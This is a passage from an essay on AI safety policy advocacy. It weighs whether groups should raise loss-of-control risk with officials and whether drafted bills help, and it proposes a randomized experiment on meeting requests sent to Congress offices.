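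Caution of this kind may help with first meetings, but it can lead to rules that address the wrong problem. Suppose a group worried about losing control of AI tells a minister only about fake videos. The minister passes a law requiring labels on them and considers AI dealt with. The law does not make dangerous systems safer, and the group now has to persuade the minister that more is needed. Attention went elsewhere in a real case at the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. According to the CeSIA essay, child safety was the main AI risk on the G7's agenda in 2026, and its ministers' declaration did not mention loss of control. Child safety is a worthwhile subject for ministers, but advocates who had hoped for action on extinction would have gained little.

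Even the right rule may not last if nobody in government knows what it is for. An official who believes a safety test exists to catch offensive language will probably drop the test once the language improves. The head of CeSIA would therefore rather explain the whole problem to officials than give them a list of recommendations.

A group can sometimes reasonably leave catastrophe out of its case. DNA screening will work just as well if a health minister supports it because of ordinary terrorism. The head of CeSIA accepts that it can make sense to hold back in a first meeting when the proposal does not depend on believing in catastrophe. But being frank may do less harm than cautious groups think, as ControlAI found with its statement on extinction. Leaving out the danger is riskiest when the rule has to be designed around it.

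### Two meanings of "we have proposals"

Much of this dispute comes from people talking about different degrees of access. Muehlhauser was asking what a government could do that would reduce the risk, which is a question about uptake. The head of CeSIA is mostly describing officials who have never had a meeting on the subject. Both can be right, because an official who has never heard of the problem will not read a draft bill, while officials who already accept it, the kind Bowerman's claim was about, will not learn much from another warning.

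They also use "proposal" to mean different things. Researchers suggested in 2021 that the American government should promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on safety standards. A similar idea is ninth on Muehlhauser's list. Green-Lowe included it among his orphans in 2025 because, as far as he knew, nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Whether the proposal existed by then depends on whether an idea counts as a proposal, or only a specific request that an official can act on.

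Green-Lowe's own advice narrows the gap between the two sides. He tells researchers to write bills, letters and charters with specific names and numbers, because the work exposes problems that a general paper can miss. CAIP, for example, learned from staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the institute did not want to enforce AI safety rules, so the bill needed a new office to enforce them. Green-Lowe's advice implies that he agrees finished proposals were scarce, though he blames the way researchers spend their time.

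### A test that could separate the explanations

A group could test part of this by copying Kalla and Broockman's method. It would email every office in Congress to request a meeting about the same danger, and include a one-page summary of a drafted bill in a random half of the emails. The other emails would ask only to discuss the problem. If the summary made no difference to who agreed to meet, that would support the view that proposals hardly matter at this stage.

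Once an office had agreed, the group would need to choose at random again between leaving the full draft and leaving a general briefing. Otherwise it would be comparing offices attracted by a bill with offices attracted by a conversation. It could then record which offices asked it back within six months, and later which ones cosponsored a bill or put the idea into one of their own. The group could also send its requests in random order over a year. If a scare happened halfway through, it could compare similar offices that had received the same email before and after the scare.

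Congress is rather small for this. With 535 offices and the 43 per cent success rate from the donor experiment, the group could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 12 percentage points in the share of offices that agreed to meet. An effect on uptake would be even harder to detect, because about 5 per cent of the offices in the donor experiment cosponsored the bill, and a draft would have to more than double that rate to show a clear effect. The more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States would make a better sample, though they may not want the same things as members of Congress.

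The experiment would also test only whether a proposal is precise. A badly designed bill might get as many meetings as a sound one, because a scheduler cannot tell them apart. And a group that believes in its draft may not want to withhold it from half of Congress, even for a few months.

A smaller version would cost almost nothing. Wasil began handing out a printed page halfway through his trip, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of his experience and the timing of the meetings. If he had tossed a coin before each meeting to decide whether to leave a page, and noted who wrote back, he would have had 50 to 70 results. That is enough to detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence than anyone has now about what a written proposal does for a small group.
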